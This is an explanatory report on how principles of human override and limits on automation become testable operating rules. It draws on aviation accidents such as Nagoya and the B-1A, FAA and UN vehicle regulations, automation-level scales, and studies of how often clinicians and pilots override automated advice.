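# Turning principles of human override and control into operating rules for automated systems

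## Principles of human control and what a usable rule needs

Automated systems fly aircraft, run chemical plants and steer cars, and in most of these settings a person remains responsible for the result. Regulators, engineers and researchers have written many statements about how people and machines should share the work. Almost all of these statements include the same three principles: people should be able to override the machine, it should act alone only within limits, and it may help more when the person has too much to do. Turning these principles into operating rules, which are instructions precise enough for a machine to execute and an inspector to test, is a separate task. Much of the early work on it comes from aviation, where computers took over large parts of the pilot's job in the late twentieth century.

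A designer given the principle "the operator must be able to override the system" still doesn't know which operator it means (an airliner has two pilots), or whether overriding means pressing a disconnect button, pushing against the controls or typing in a new target. The designer also doesn't know how fast the system must yield, whether it may re-engage by itself afterwards, or whether the operator must still be able to override it when about to make a serious mistake.

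The operator also needs a way to know whether the override worked. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a crash at Nagoya, Japan, in which the pilots accidentally put their Airbus into go-around mode, which trims the aircraft to climb so that it can abandon a landing. Believing they had switched the mode off, they pushed the nose down to continue the approach, but the aircraft kept pitching up until it stalled. The pilots were already trying to override the automation, so a rule granting them the right to do so would not have helped.

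### Billings's chain of principles

In 1989 the Air Transport Association, the trade body of the US airlines, complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between pilot and machine. Charles Billings (1991) tried to supply one in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA. US regulations give the pilot in command nearly unlimited authority, so that the pilot can carry the ultimate responsibility for safety. Billings treated this as an axiom and derived the rest of his philosophy from it.

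The person responsible for a flight must be in command of it. To command, the person must be involved, which for Billings means having an active role, either flying the aircraft or managing the people and machines that fly it. To be involved, the person needs information about the flight and the automation. The person must also be able to monitor the automation, because automation fails, and flight computers tend to fail in ways nobody predicted. Monitoring works only if the automation is predictable, because a pilot notices a fault by comparing what the system is doing with what it normally does.

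Billings added two more principles. The automation must be able to monitor the human, since humans fail too. Each party must also know what the other is trying to do, because neither can detect a departure from a plan it doesn't know.

The middle of the chain is especially useful. Billings cites a China Airlines 747 that got into trouble off San Francisco after an engine failed. The crew missed several clearly visible indications that the autopilot was working at its limits. The pilots were legally in command the whole time, but Billings traces the mishap at least partly to their being too remote from the details of what the machine was doing. A rule that protected only their authority would not have addressed that problem.

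The chain lacks the detail a specification needs, though. Its first step is a norm that whoever carries the responsibility should have the power. The steps about involvement and information are claims about human psychology, with no quantities attached. Billings warns that too much information can be at least as dangerous as too little, but gives no figure for either. He writes that the report "does not purport to be a designer's handbook" and that he wants to raise questions for designers to answer before they begin.

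Twelve years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rewrote several of these principles as numbered requirements. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the FAA's Human Factors Design Standard, states that automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role" and "shall behave predictably". Standards bodies normally reserve "shall" for binding requirements, and the chapter uses only "should" for manual override. The wording is stricter than Billings's, but an inspector still has no test to run, because no instrument shows that a user has lost the command role. The override clause also makes an exception when "there is not enough time for the user to make a decision", but it does not specify a number of seconds or who judges whether the time has run out.

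### Ten levels of automation, four kinds of function

Discussions of "command" also tend to treat automation as either on or off, although engineers already had terms for the degrees in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Their work introduced a ten-step scale of levels of automation that researchers still use. The table paraphrases the simplified version in Inagaki (2003), *Adaptive Automation*. The right-hand column, which is not part of the scale, gives the inferred result if the person does nothing.

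| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead, and the person hears of it |
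| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead, and the person hears nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead, and the person may hear nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

The dividing line is between levels 5 and 6. Level 5 is a consent rule, under which the machine waits for approval before acting. Level 6 is a veto window, in which the machine announces an action, waits for a fixed time and then proceeds unless somebody stops it. The two look almost the same when an attentive operator agrees with the action, but if the operator has left the room, the level 5 machine does not act and the level 6 machine does.

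A consent rule can leave an emergency untreated because nobody pressed a button, while a veto window can let a mistaken action through before anyone stops it. Billings suggested that requiring consent might keep pilots involved, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to stop it from becoming perfunctory. If an operator approves everything by reflex, a level 5 system is in practice close to level 7.

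The level numbers are also easy to misuse because they do not measure one quantity. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. Other scales also number their steps differently. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a separate ten-level scale used by McDaniel, who presented a paper on rules for automation in fighter cockpits in 1988. McDaniel's level 6 requires a person's consent, so a contract that capped a system at "level 6" would require approval on that scale but let the machine act on the first scale if the person did not respond.

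A single level of automation for a whole system is too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can have its own level. Inagaki gives examples of all four.

- Acquiring information includes filtering it. If an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors may detect the fire while the warning system holds back the bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds have passed since the speed at which the pilots must commit to taking off.
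- The enhanced ground proximity warning system does analysis. It compares the aircraft's position and path with a terrain database to work out where the two may conflict, and can colour the terrain on a display red, amber or green according to its height relative to the aircraft.
- For deciding, there is the airborne collision-avoidance system, which picks a manoeuvre and tells the pilots to "climb". They should begin within five seconds, but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki puts this at level 4. The system has no means of moving the controls itself.
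- An office photocopier shows the range within acting: it can sort and staple, sort only, or leave both jobs to the user.

The division matters because "override" means something different in each class. Any pilot can override the collision-avoidance system by ignoring its advice. Overriding the fire-bell filter is nearly impossible because the pilots may not know during those seconds that the system has held anything back. An operator can therefore have full authority over actions but very little over the information used to choose them.

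It is unclear how much weight designers should give the levels. Drawing on more than a decade of teaching engineers about human operators, Cummings (2014) writes in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that engineers want clear, preferably quantitative criteria, but that the levels were never meant to be rigid ones. She credits the levels with giving engineers a language for comparing designs. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with their fellow researcher Kaber, are less comfortable with the levels. They agree with him that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. It seems safest to use the scale to name an arrangement, such as "waits for approval", and not to predict how well people will perform under it. A rule should then describe the arrangement in words and omit its level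 number.

### The parts of an operating rule

The fire-bell filter is simple, but it comes closer to a usable rule than anything in Billings's chain. Instruments can measure its conditions, its action is definite, and an inspector could check it in a simulator with a stopwatch. A rule of this kind needs six parts. The table illustrates them with an invented example, a controller that may shut the inlet valve of a storage tank.

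| Part | What it settles | Tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who or what may act | The controller may act; the operator on shift may cancel |
| Observable condition | The reading that brings the rule into force | The level sensor reads above 95% for three seconds |
| Permitted action | What the actor may do, and no more | Sound an alarm, then close the inlet valve |
| Time limit | How long each step may take | The operator has 20 seconds from the alarm to cancel |
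| Default | What happens if nobody responds | The valve closes |
| Record | What the system stores for later inspection | The times of the reading, the alarm, any cancellation and the valve's movement |

A rule's condition has to be something that a sensor can read or that two inspectors would agree on. "When the tank is dangerously full" fails because whoever reads the rule must still judge what counts as dangerous. "When the operator is overloaded" is worse because no gauge measures overload.

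The default is the easiest part to leave out, perhaps because people picture an operator who answers. Billings points out that when a pilot deliberately decides to do nothing, a monitoring system cannot tell that decision from a failure to act. Silence may mean agreement, distraction or a heart attack. The machine can't tell which, so the rule has to state beforehand how to treat silence. The right default depends on which mistake would do more harm. Closing the tank's valve needlessly loses some production, but leaving it open may flood the site, so the machine should close it if nobody answers. Where the action is irreversible and delay does little harm, the machine should wait. The six-part form requires the rule's writers to choose a default but leaves the choice to them.

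The record lets an inspector check how the rule works in practice as well as how it is written. The inspector can also use it to detect some of the perfunctory consent that worried Billings. If the log for a consent rule shows an operator approving every request within half a second, the operator is probably not giving the requests much review.

A rule can have every part in place and still be a bad rule. Gawron describes a wind-shear warning on the DC-9 airliner that stayed suppressed for seven seconds while the flaps were moving. (Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction.) In July 1994, an aircraft approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, met severe wind shear at 275 feet with its flaps in motion, and crashed. The suppression rule was exact, but its designers had not foreseen that combination. Testing can reveal such a case when a rule is exact, but not when it is as vague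 as "the pilot must be informed".

Early researchers knew their principles were far from being rules of this sort. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, written for the US Navy, dealt with adaptive automation, which takes over tasks or hands them back during operation. Its principles resemble Billings's. The pilot stays in charge and aware of what the automation is doing, the system seeks the pilot's consent, and designers fix the roles of pilot and automation early on, with "explicit rules of conduct". The report concedes that designers can't use these principles until much conceptual analysis and empirical research has been done. It describes the existing guidance as mostly "armchair" analysis and opinion drawn from experience with earlier systems.

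The report offers ten design questions with candidate answers instead of rules. They include who does the adapting, when it happens and how the pilot learns of it, which correspond roughly to the actor, the condition and part of the action. None of the questions covers what should happen if the pilot doesn't answer a request for consent, although elsewhere the report allows for action without consent when waiting would have immediate, dire consequences. The longest lists of candidate answers are for the condition, and include mission events, brain waves, heart-rate variability and a simple workload threshold. The report found little evidence on whether pilots could use adaptive aids efficiently.

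## How a right to override becomes a specification

McDaniel, who worked at a US Air Force research laboratory in Ohio, complained in *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation* (1988) that ideas about automating fighter cockpits were vague and scattered across many documents. The paper offers sixteen rules that might one day become a design standard, six of which concern override. These six come closer to a specification than Billings's principles do, although they give no forces or times.

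McDaniel's reasoning for the rules, like Billings's, starts from the US regulation that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft. McDaniel concluded that an automated function acts only on authority the pilot has delegated to it. The delegation depends on the function performing acceptably, and the pilot must be able to withdraw it at will, with no exceptions. McDaniel regarded fighters as the worst case for a designer, because one person operates a very complex machine and the fighting may last only seconds. McDaniel thought that a procedure that works in a fighter may well work elsewhere, but that the converse did not appear to hold.

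### McDaniel's sixteen rules

The table paraphrases McDaniel's six rules on override and the handover that follows it. The right-hand column, added for this report, lists what a designer would still have to decide.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pilot can override, disable or disconnect automated functions | Which of the three applies to which function |
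| 7 | All automated functions in an aircraft have consistent operation, feedback and override | How alike two functions must be |
| 8 | When the pilot disables a function or selects manual backup, the cockpit displays that status | Where, how prominently and for how long |
| 12 | Any manual override is continuously available, and takes a single control action if the function is critical | Which functions are critical, and how to prevent accidental use |
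| 15 | After an override, the function holds a safe or neutral state until the pilot has taken control | Which state is safe, and what counts as taking control |
| 16 | After a failure, the function also cues the pilot to take control while it holds that state | How soon the cue must come, and what happens if the pilot ignores it |

Rule 12 is nearly testable as written. An inspector can count the control actions and try the override in every mode. Rule 15 is the most original of the six because it covers the time between the machine releasing control and the person taking over. Many statements about human control leave out this period, as if the handover were instant.

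The other ten rules mostly give the pilot the means to decide whether an override is necessary. Six of them concern information. The pilot can find out the status of any function (rule 2), and the system acknowledges every input (rule 4). The system shows only relevant information (rule 9). It shows no erroneous information and marks uncertain data as such (rule 10). It also shows how many backup levels still work (rule 13) and how much time remains when there is a delay (rule 14).

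Two rules deal with failure. A failed function should not endanger the aircraft or needlessly degrade other functions (rule 5), and a critical function needs a manual backup, redundant automation or both (rule 11). The remaining two concern permission. The pilot must give informed consent before an automated process can fire weapons (rule 3). Automation may take over from an incapacitated pilot only after querying the pilot and getting no response (rule 6). Rule 6 has a condition, an action and a default, and lacks only the number of seconds to wait for a response.

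Rules 1 and 12 are in some tension, since rule 1 requires that the pilot be able to override automated functions, while rule 12 begins with "If a manual override exists". McDaniel's examples show why rule 12 is conditional. The Space Shuttle was so unstable that astronauts could not fly it manually, so NASA gave it four primary flight computers. The system compared their results and ignored any computer whose results differed from the others. A different contractor supplied a fifth computer as a backup, on the assumption that other programmers would not make the same mistake.

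McDaniel also describes an unnamed aircraft with a manual backup so difficult to operate that crews had lost aircraft while practising with it. Its switching mechanism sometimes engaged only part of the backup, which left the aircraft in a configuration nobody could operate. McDaniel judged this backup riskier than having none. This case is awkward for a philosophy that allows no exceptions, and McDaniel concedes that designers will sometimes be unable to apply the rules strictly.

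Reaction time also limits a person's ability to override a system. McDaniel estimates that a pilot who watches an automated function continuously can intervene about one second after it malfunctions. A pilot busy with something else needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has gone wrong and decide what to do. An aircraft flying fast and low may not survive that long. A specification for override must therefore account for the person's reaction time as well as the machine's response time. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver-assistance systems in cars, requires that the driver be able to override or deactivate the system at any time and that the system's actions stay controllable given the driver's likely reaction time.

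### Four different actions

McDaniel's first rule lists "override, disable, or disconnect" without defining them. At least four different actions go by the name of override:

- Disconnecting switches a function off and hands its task to the person. A pilot who presses the disconnect button on the control wheel is flying the aircraft from then on.
- Overpowering means working against a function that is still switched on, as a driver does who turns the steering wheel against a lane-keeping system.
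- Correcting leaves the function on but changes its target or adds to its output. A pilot can select a new heading, or on some aircraft add force when the autopilot's manoeuvre seems unsatisfactory, which Inagaki calls "supervisory override".
- Stopping ends the process itself. An emergency-stop button on a conveyor belt does this, and nobody carries on with the task afterwards.

A conveyor belt can stop safely, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger. Disconnecting the machine is safe only if somebody is ready to take over. Overpowering it is faster, because the person does what comes naturally in an emergency, but the machine may keep working against them. Correcting it keeps the machine's help, but the person may be wrong about which mode it is in.

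Regulators also use "override" in different senses. FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular on autopilots and related systems, defines an override as an action intended to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what a function is doing without first disengaging it. Under this definition, pressing the disconnect button is not an override, although most people would call it one. In May 2026 the UK proposed changing "override" to "deactivate" in the introduction to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, according to *UN R157* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

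If a rule requires only "an override," a manufacturer could comply by providing a disconnect button, even if the machine still resists anyone who grabs the controls instead.

### Nagoya: a push that the autopilot cancelled

The Nagoya crash described earlier, which happened in 1994, shows what can go wrong when a person tries to overpower a machine that its designers did not build to yield. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the sequence:

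1. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when, at about 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode. Thrust increased and the aircraft, an Airbus A300, levelled off above its descent path.
2. The captain noticed the mode and told the first officer to disengage it, but it stayed active.
3. The crew engaged the autopilot. In go-around mode its task was to raise the nose and climb.
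4. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the descent path. This moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, in the nose-down direction.
5. The autopilot responded by moving the whole tailplane in the nose-up direction, from about 5 degrees to about 12 degrees, close to the end of its travel.
6. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the tailplane stayed where the autopilot had put it.
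7. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust. The engines hang below the wings, so the extra thrust pushed the nose up further.
8. The captain took over, could not get the nose down and tried to climb away. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and fell. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

An autopilot of this kind compares the aircraft's actual path with its target and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Unless the designers include a separate test for the pilot's force, it corrects for a pilot pushing the nose down in the same way as it corrects for a gust. As the first officer pushed harder to descend, the autopilot trimmed the aircraft further toward a climb.

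On this type of aircraft, a hard push on the column disconnected the autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode. McDaniel's rule 7 forbids this kind of inconsistency. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect in go-around mode too, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

The disconnect button worked, but by then disconnecting the autopilot was not enough. The autopilot's last correction stayed in place, so the pilots received an aircraft that was badly out of trim, and no warning alerted them directly to this. McDaniel's rule 15, which calls for a safe or neutral state during the handover, covers the problem in principle, but a designer could have read "neutral" as "the autopilot stops moving things", which it did when the pilots pressed the button.

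### The numbers behind an override

US airworthiness rules now address the Nagoya problem explicitly. The current regulation for large aircraft dates from FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which applied to new designs and significant changes to existing ones. eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* requires that the autopilot create no potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. In an example that closely fits Nagoya, the circular advises that automatic trim should not run against the crew's override in a way that would cause unacceptable motion once the autopilot disengages.

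The regulation does not require the autopilot to disengage when a pilot pushes on the controls, and the circular accepts two designs. In the first, the autopilot disengages when one or both pilots apply significant force. In the second, it stays engaged, but the crew's push must not lead to a hazard, even if they hold it for a long time and suddenly release it. *SE032*, a set of recommendations on autopilot design, prefers the first approach and adds that the crew should receive an alert if the aircraft's response differs significantly from the autopilot's commands. It also warns against autopilots that disconnect while properly correcting a deviation.

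"Significant force" still needs a figure. The circular reports that 25 pounds at the control column or wheel has worked as the threshold on some aircraft types, outside the approach phase. Some aircraft use higher forces for approach, landing and go-around to reduce nuisance disconnections. The autopilot should stay engaged if a pilot gently bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat. Designers have to set the threshold high enough that an accidental bump doesn't disconnect the autopilot close to the ground, but low enough that a pilot who means to take over can reach it.

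Car regulators went through a similar argument. A 2016 draft of UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention" by automatic steering. OICA, the carmakers' international association, proposed objective thresholds instead in *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2016). The regulation now limits the force a driver needs to override certain automatic steering systems to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres of water. The limit applies to corrective steering, which makes brief adjustments to keep a car in its lane, and emergency steering, which swerves to avoid a collision. The manufacturer must explain how the design meets the limit, and the system then goes through vehicle tests.

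The 25 pounds for aircraft (about 111 newtons) and the 50 newtons for cars have different purposes, so comparing them doesn't show that cars yield twice as readily. The 25 pounds is a trigger, below which the autopilot may stay connected. This protects against accidental overrides. The 50 newtons is a ceiling on the effort a driver needs to overpower the system, whether or not the system switches off. It protects people who are weak, tired or in an awkward position. A complete specification has both, and the trigger has to be lower than the ceiling.

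UN Regulation 157, issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars that keep their own lane and speed while the driver does something else. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records an amendment that raised their maximum speed to 130 km/h. The driver's steering must override the system's when it exceeds a "reasonable threshold" designed to prevent unintentional override. The threshold must include a specified force and duration, and must vary with criteria that include whether the driver is paying attention. The regulation gives no values, so the manufacturer chooses them and must justify them to the technical service that tests the vehicle.

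Leaving out the number has an advantage. A fixed force suits a driver who is already steering, but one who has been reading may lurch against the wheel when startled. But an outsider with a force gauge then needs the manufacturer's file as well as the regulation to tell whether a car complies.

The table sets out what each set of rules contains.

| Quantity | US rules for large aircraft | UN Regulation 79, corrective and emergency steering | UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping |
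|---|---|---|---|
| Control force | 25 lb has served as a trigger on some types (guidance, not law) | At most 50 N to override | The manufacturer sets and justifies a threshold |
| Duration | A long, light push must not become hazardous | The 50 N clauses give none | The manufacturer sets and justifies it |
| State at handover | Only a minor disturbance in normal conditions, a significant one in rare or abnormal ones | The 50 N clauses give none | The driver must be steering when the system switches off |
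| Accidental override | A gentle bump must not disconnect the autopilot | Override takes a "deliberate action" | A long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs are examples of protection |
| Notice to the person | Visual and audible warning when the autopilot disengages | Visual signal for every corrective intervention | Visual signal on switching off, with sound unless an audible takeover request came first |

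The least precise entry is how much disturbance a disconnection may cause. The US regulation calls this a transient, meaning a disturbance in the controls or flight path that neither the crew's inputs nor the environment explains. A minor transient may cause "a slight increase in flightcrew workload", but it would not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can deal with it well within their capabilities. A significant transient may cause non-fatal injuries to passengers, but handling it must not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength from the pilot. So even one of the more exact override rules in use relies partly on crew workload, which in practice test pilots have to judge.

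McDaniel's demand for a single control action conflicts to some degree with preventing accidental use. A double press is hard to do by mistake, but it is two actions, and a frightened person may manage only one. Regulation 157 permits a single input that lasts longer than a set time, which would satisfy both aims, but the person has to hold the button for longer.

The US regulation does this by specifying where the controls must be. Each pilot must have a quick-disengagement control for the autopilot on the control wheel, and controls for the automatic throttle must be on the thrust levers, so pilots can reach them without letting go of what they are already holding. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command, because an override is itself equipment that can break.

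### When has the person taken control?

McDaniel's rule 15 ends the handover once the pilot has taken control, and mentions the pilot's "initial control input" as the sign that this has happened. That may be enough in an aircraft, where the pilot is sitting at the controls and has normally been paying attention, but a first touch of the pedals is very weak evidence that a driver who has been watching a film has taken control of a car.

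Regulation 157 therefore makes the effect of a pedal depend on whether the driver is holding the steering wheel. If the driver brakes harder than the system while holding the wheel, the system switches off. If the driver brakes harder without holding the wheel, the car brakes as the driver demands, but the system keeps steering and prompts the driver to take over. While such a prompt is active, the system may also switch off once the driver is holding the wheel and attentive. A driver counts as attentive if a sensor confirms, for example, that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors.

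The car keeps driving itself during the handover. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver doesn't respond, the system starts a manoeuvre to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. These rules give "safe or neutral state" a specific meaning, and an inspector on a test track could check all of them except perhaps the attention criterion, which uses looking at the road as a proxy for attention, because drivers can look at a road without taking it in.

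The regulation also allows exceptions that McDaniel's philosophy rules out. The system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is creating an imminent risk of collision. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. Whether a machine should have that power is a question about final authority, but the drafting is fairly good because it states the conditions and requires a record. The car's data recorder must log every reduction or suppression of driver input, with a timestamp accurate to within one second. It must also log each deactivation and whether the driver used the button, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake.

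These clauses may not govern every new automated car. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A separate proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under the broader regulation.

### The B-1A: an override that the crew forgot

In the 1984 crash of a B-1A bomber, the override worked as intended but the crew forgot about it, whereas at Nagoya the machine worked against the override. McDaniel uses the B-1A accident to argue that pilots need a way to keep track of which functions they control and which the aircraft controls.

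The B-1A could sweep its wings back for high speed and forward for low speed. When the wings move forward, the point at which their lift acts moves forward too. The aircraft's centre of gravity has to follow, so the B-1A pumped fuel between tanks, normally automatically. On this flight, the pilot forgot that the fuel transfer was in manual mode. McDaniel adds that the pilot "was not adequately informed".

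The wings moved forward but the fuel stayed where it was, leaving the centre of gravity too far behind the centre of lift, which tends to raise the nose. An aircraft loaded this way becomes harder to control, which should have warned the pilot, but another automated system was improving the aircraft's stability and hid the deterioration. By the time the problem became apparent, the pilot could not recover. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing one crew member and injuring another.

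The pilot had authority throughout this sequence. The fuel system followed its last instruction, and the stability system worked normally. The fuel system would have met a specification that covered only the forces, buttons and transients involved in overriding. The missing rule would cover the minutes or hours after an override, when the person is doing a task that the machine usually does and has no reminder of it.

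McDaniel's rule 8 requires the cockpit to display that a function is in manual mode. A small lamp or the position of a switch could meet this rule, but a crew occupied with a flight test could overlook either. The US regulation on autopilots is stricter for the systems it covers. It requires an indication of the current mode and does not accept the position of a selector switch as one. The circular adds that experience in service has shown that even a proper mode display may not get the crew's attention, especially when they are busy. If missing a mode change would be dangerous, designers should consider an alert.

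For the B-1A, a better rule would have tied the reminder to the moment when the manual setting became dangerous. For example, if the crew commanded the wings forward while fuel transfer was in manual, the aircraft could sound a warning and hold the wings until the crew confirmed. The aircraft could detect this condition from two switch positions, without estimating what the pilot remembers. This hypothetical rule would delay a crew that urgently needed the wings forward, so the designers would have to decide whether that delay is worse than the hazard.

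### Do people override when they should?

A working override is useful only if people use it at the right times. Researchers have measured this most often in medicine, where software checks prescriptions. The software warns the doctor of an allergy, a drug interaction or an unsuitable dose, and the doctor either changes the order or dismisses the warning. Dismissing it overrides the software's advice and usually takes only a click or two.

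*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts and found that prescribers had overridden about 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. A review of 23 studies by Poly and colleagues (2020) found average override rates from 46% to 96%, with reviewers judging between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

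With a spread that wide, an average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or alert. The differences between types of alert in the outpatient study are more useful. Prescribers overrode about 77% of warnings about patient allergies and 78% of recommendations related to kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. Many allergy warnings presumably concerned drugs that the patient was known to tolerate, so prescribers were right to dismiss them.

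Some arithmetic shows why the rate is so uninformative. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct, *a* the share of correct alerts that people override and *b* the share of incorrect alerts that they override. Then:

override rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

An administrator who sees only a hospital's override rate cannot tell whether its doctors are overriding the right alerts. Suppose that only 20% of one hospital's alerts are correct, and that its doctors follow those and dismiss the rest. The override rate is 80%, and every decision is right. If 80% of the alerts at a second hospital are correct, and its doctors dismiss exactly those and follow the rest, the override rate is also 80%, but every decision is wrong.

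Low override rates are also ambiguous. If doctors override 5% of alerts, the software may be excellent, or the doctors may be accepting whatever appears on the screen. Setting a target for the override rate would make the problem worse, because staff could meet it without making better decisions.

In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) reviewed 2,448 overridden alerts and judged about 82% of the overrides appropriate. They counted 16.5 actual or potential drug-related injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap suggests that the reviewers' judgements separated riskier overrides from safer ones, although a reviewer who knows that a patient came to harm may be more likely to judge the override inappropriate. Studies that start from overridden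 alerts also miss the opposite error, in which a doctor follows a mistaken warning and withholds a useful drug.

Aviation is a harder case because pilots have only seconds to decide. The collision-avoidance system described earlier tells pilots to climb or descend, and its calculations assume they will begin within five seconds. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, reported how pilots in the Boston area responded to its instructions. Only 13% of responses were as prompt and strong as the system assumed. In another 63%, pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but more slowly or gently, and in the remaining 24% they manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

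The pilots' compliance rate is between 13% and 76%, depending on whether a slow response counts. A rule that required "compliance" without defining it would be of little use to an inspector. The specification has to set a time limit for the first movement and a minimum climb or descent rate, because the system's calculations depend on both. The measurements are almost two decades old, so they are better evidence of how much the definition matters than of how pilots behave today.

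Not every departure from the advice was necessarily a mistake, either. Inagaki notes that the system sometimes issues unnecessary advisories. A pilot may also have seen the other aircraft or received a conflicting instruction from a controller. But manoeuvring in the opposite direction is riskier than ignoring a drug warning that looks irrelevant. When both aircraft carry the equipment, the two systems coordinate, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite may fly into the path of the other aircraft if its crew is following the advice.

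An inspector judging how an override rule works in service needs to know what the machine advised or did, how the person responded, how long the response took, and which of them was later judged right. That later judgement should cover a sample of the cases in which people went along with the machine, as well as those in which they did not. For cars, Regulation 157's recorder supplies much of the timing, but somebody still has to pay experts to judge who was right.

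## Limits on what a system may do alone

An override helps only if somebody notices the system is going wrong. Designers set limits beforehand, so a limit can hold even when nobody is watching. The table lists six ways to limit what a system does alone, and something each can miss.

| Limit on | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A ship's combat system may prepare a missile but not fire it | Harm from the permitted function |
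| Size or rate | Trading software may not send an order above a set value | Many small orders, if only the size has a cap |
| Place | A filter may hold back an engine-fire bell only below 400 feet | Danger inside the permitted area |
| Duration | Trading software may run only while the market is open | Harm that happens quickly |
| Reversibility | A program may move files to a recycle bin but not erase them | Actions that turn out to be hard to undo |
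| Consent | A controller may close a valve only after an operator approves | Approval by reflex |

Because of these gaps, most systems need several limits at once. When the effects of an action add up, as spending does, three quantities determine the worst case:

largest total = largest single action × actions per second × seconds until the machine stops

Suppose a purchasing program may place orders of up to $1,000, ten times a second, and staff need a minute to shut it down. It could spend $600,000 by mistake before they stop it. If the staff can't react faster, the designer can reduce the possible loss just as well by lowering the order rate.

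### Consent rules and veto windows

Limits on consent need the most careful wording. McDaniel's paper on fighter cockpits has its own scale of automation, from 0 to 10.

| Level | Name | What the automated function does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | Nothing; the pilot controls everything |
| 1 | Operator amplification | Strengthens or enhances the pilot's own inputs |
| 2 | Operator aiding | Gives information or suggestions only |
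| 3 | Reprogrammable | Runs without pausing, but the pilot can halt, change and restart it |
| 4 | Informed | Stops until the pilot supplies data |
| 5 | Optional path | Stops until the pilot picks from a list |
| 6 | Consent | Shows the pending action and stops until the pilot enters "GO" |
| 7 | Optional consent | Announces the action, waits for a fixed time, then acts unless the pilot overrides it |
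| 8 | Adjustable | Runs while the pilot adjusts its settings |
| 9 | Monitored | Runs; the pilot can stop and restart it but not change it |
| 10 | Total | Runs with no need for monitoring or a response, though the pilot can disable it |

McDaniel defined the levels by how a function interacts with the pilot and ignored how it works inside. A list of five options is level 5 whether a computer worked them out in flight or the pilot typed them in before takeoff. This helps an inspector, who can watch the interaction without reading any code.

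The order of the levels makes it harder to set a limit by number. Levels 4, 5 and 6 all stop if the pilot does nothing, but level 3 keeps running. A rule that allowed automation "up to level 6" would therefore permit a level 3 function, which requires no input from the pilot.

A function at level 6 needs the human's consent to act, while one at level 7 acts unless the human vetoes it in time. Each level is numbered one higher than its equivalent on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If a function proposes dropping an external fuel tank so that a fighter can escape faster, and the pilot doesn't respond because he or she is looking at another display, the function will drop the tank at level 7 but not at level 6.

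A veto window also requires fewer inputs. If 95 of every 100 proposals are right, a pilot has to approve 95 under a consent rule but cancel only five under a veto rule. The pilot still has to review all 100 to find the five bad ones, though, so effort falls by less than the number of inputs does.

McDaniel requires at least the pilot's informed consent before a system fires a weapon, so the system may not fire just because the pilot hasn't vetoed it in time. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a mode of the US Navy's Aegis combat system that also required human approval. When an enemy aircraft came within a specified range, the system prepared a missile, but an operator had to press the button to fire it. Aegis also had a fully automatic mode, for attacks that left too little time for an operator to act, in which the ship's defences operated without human intervention.

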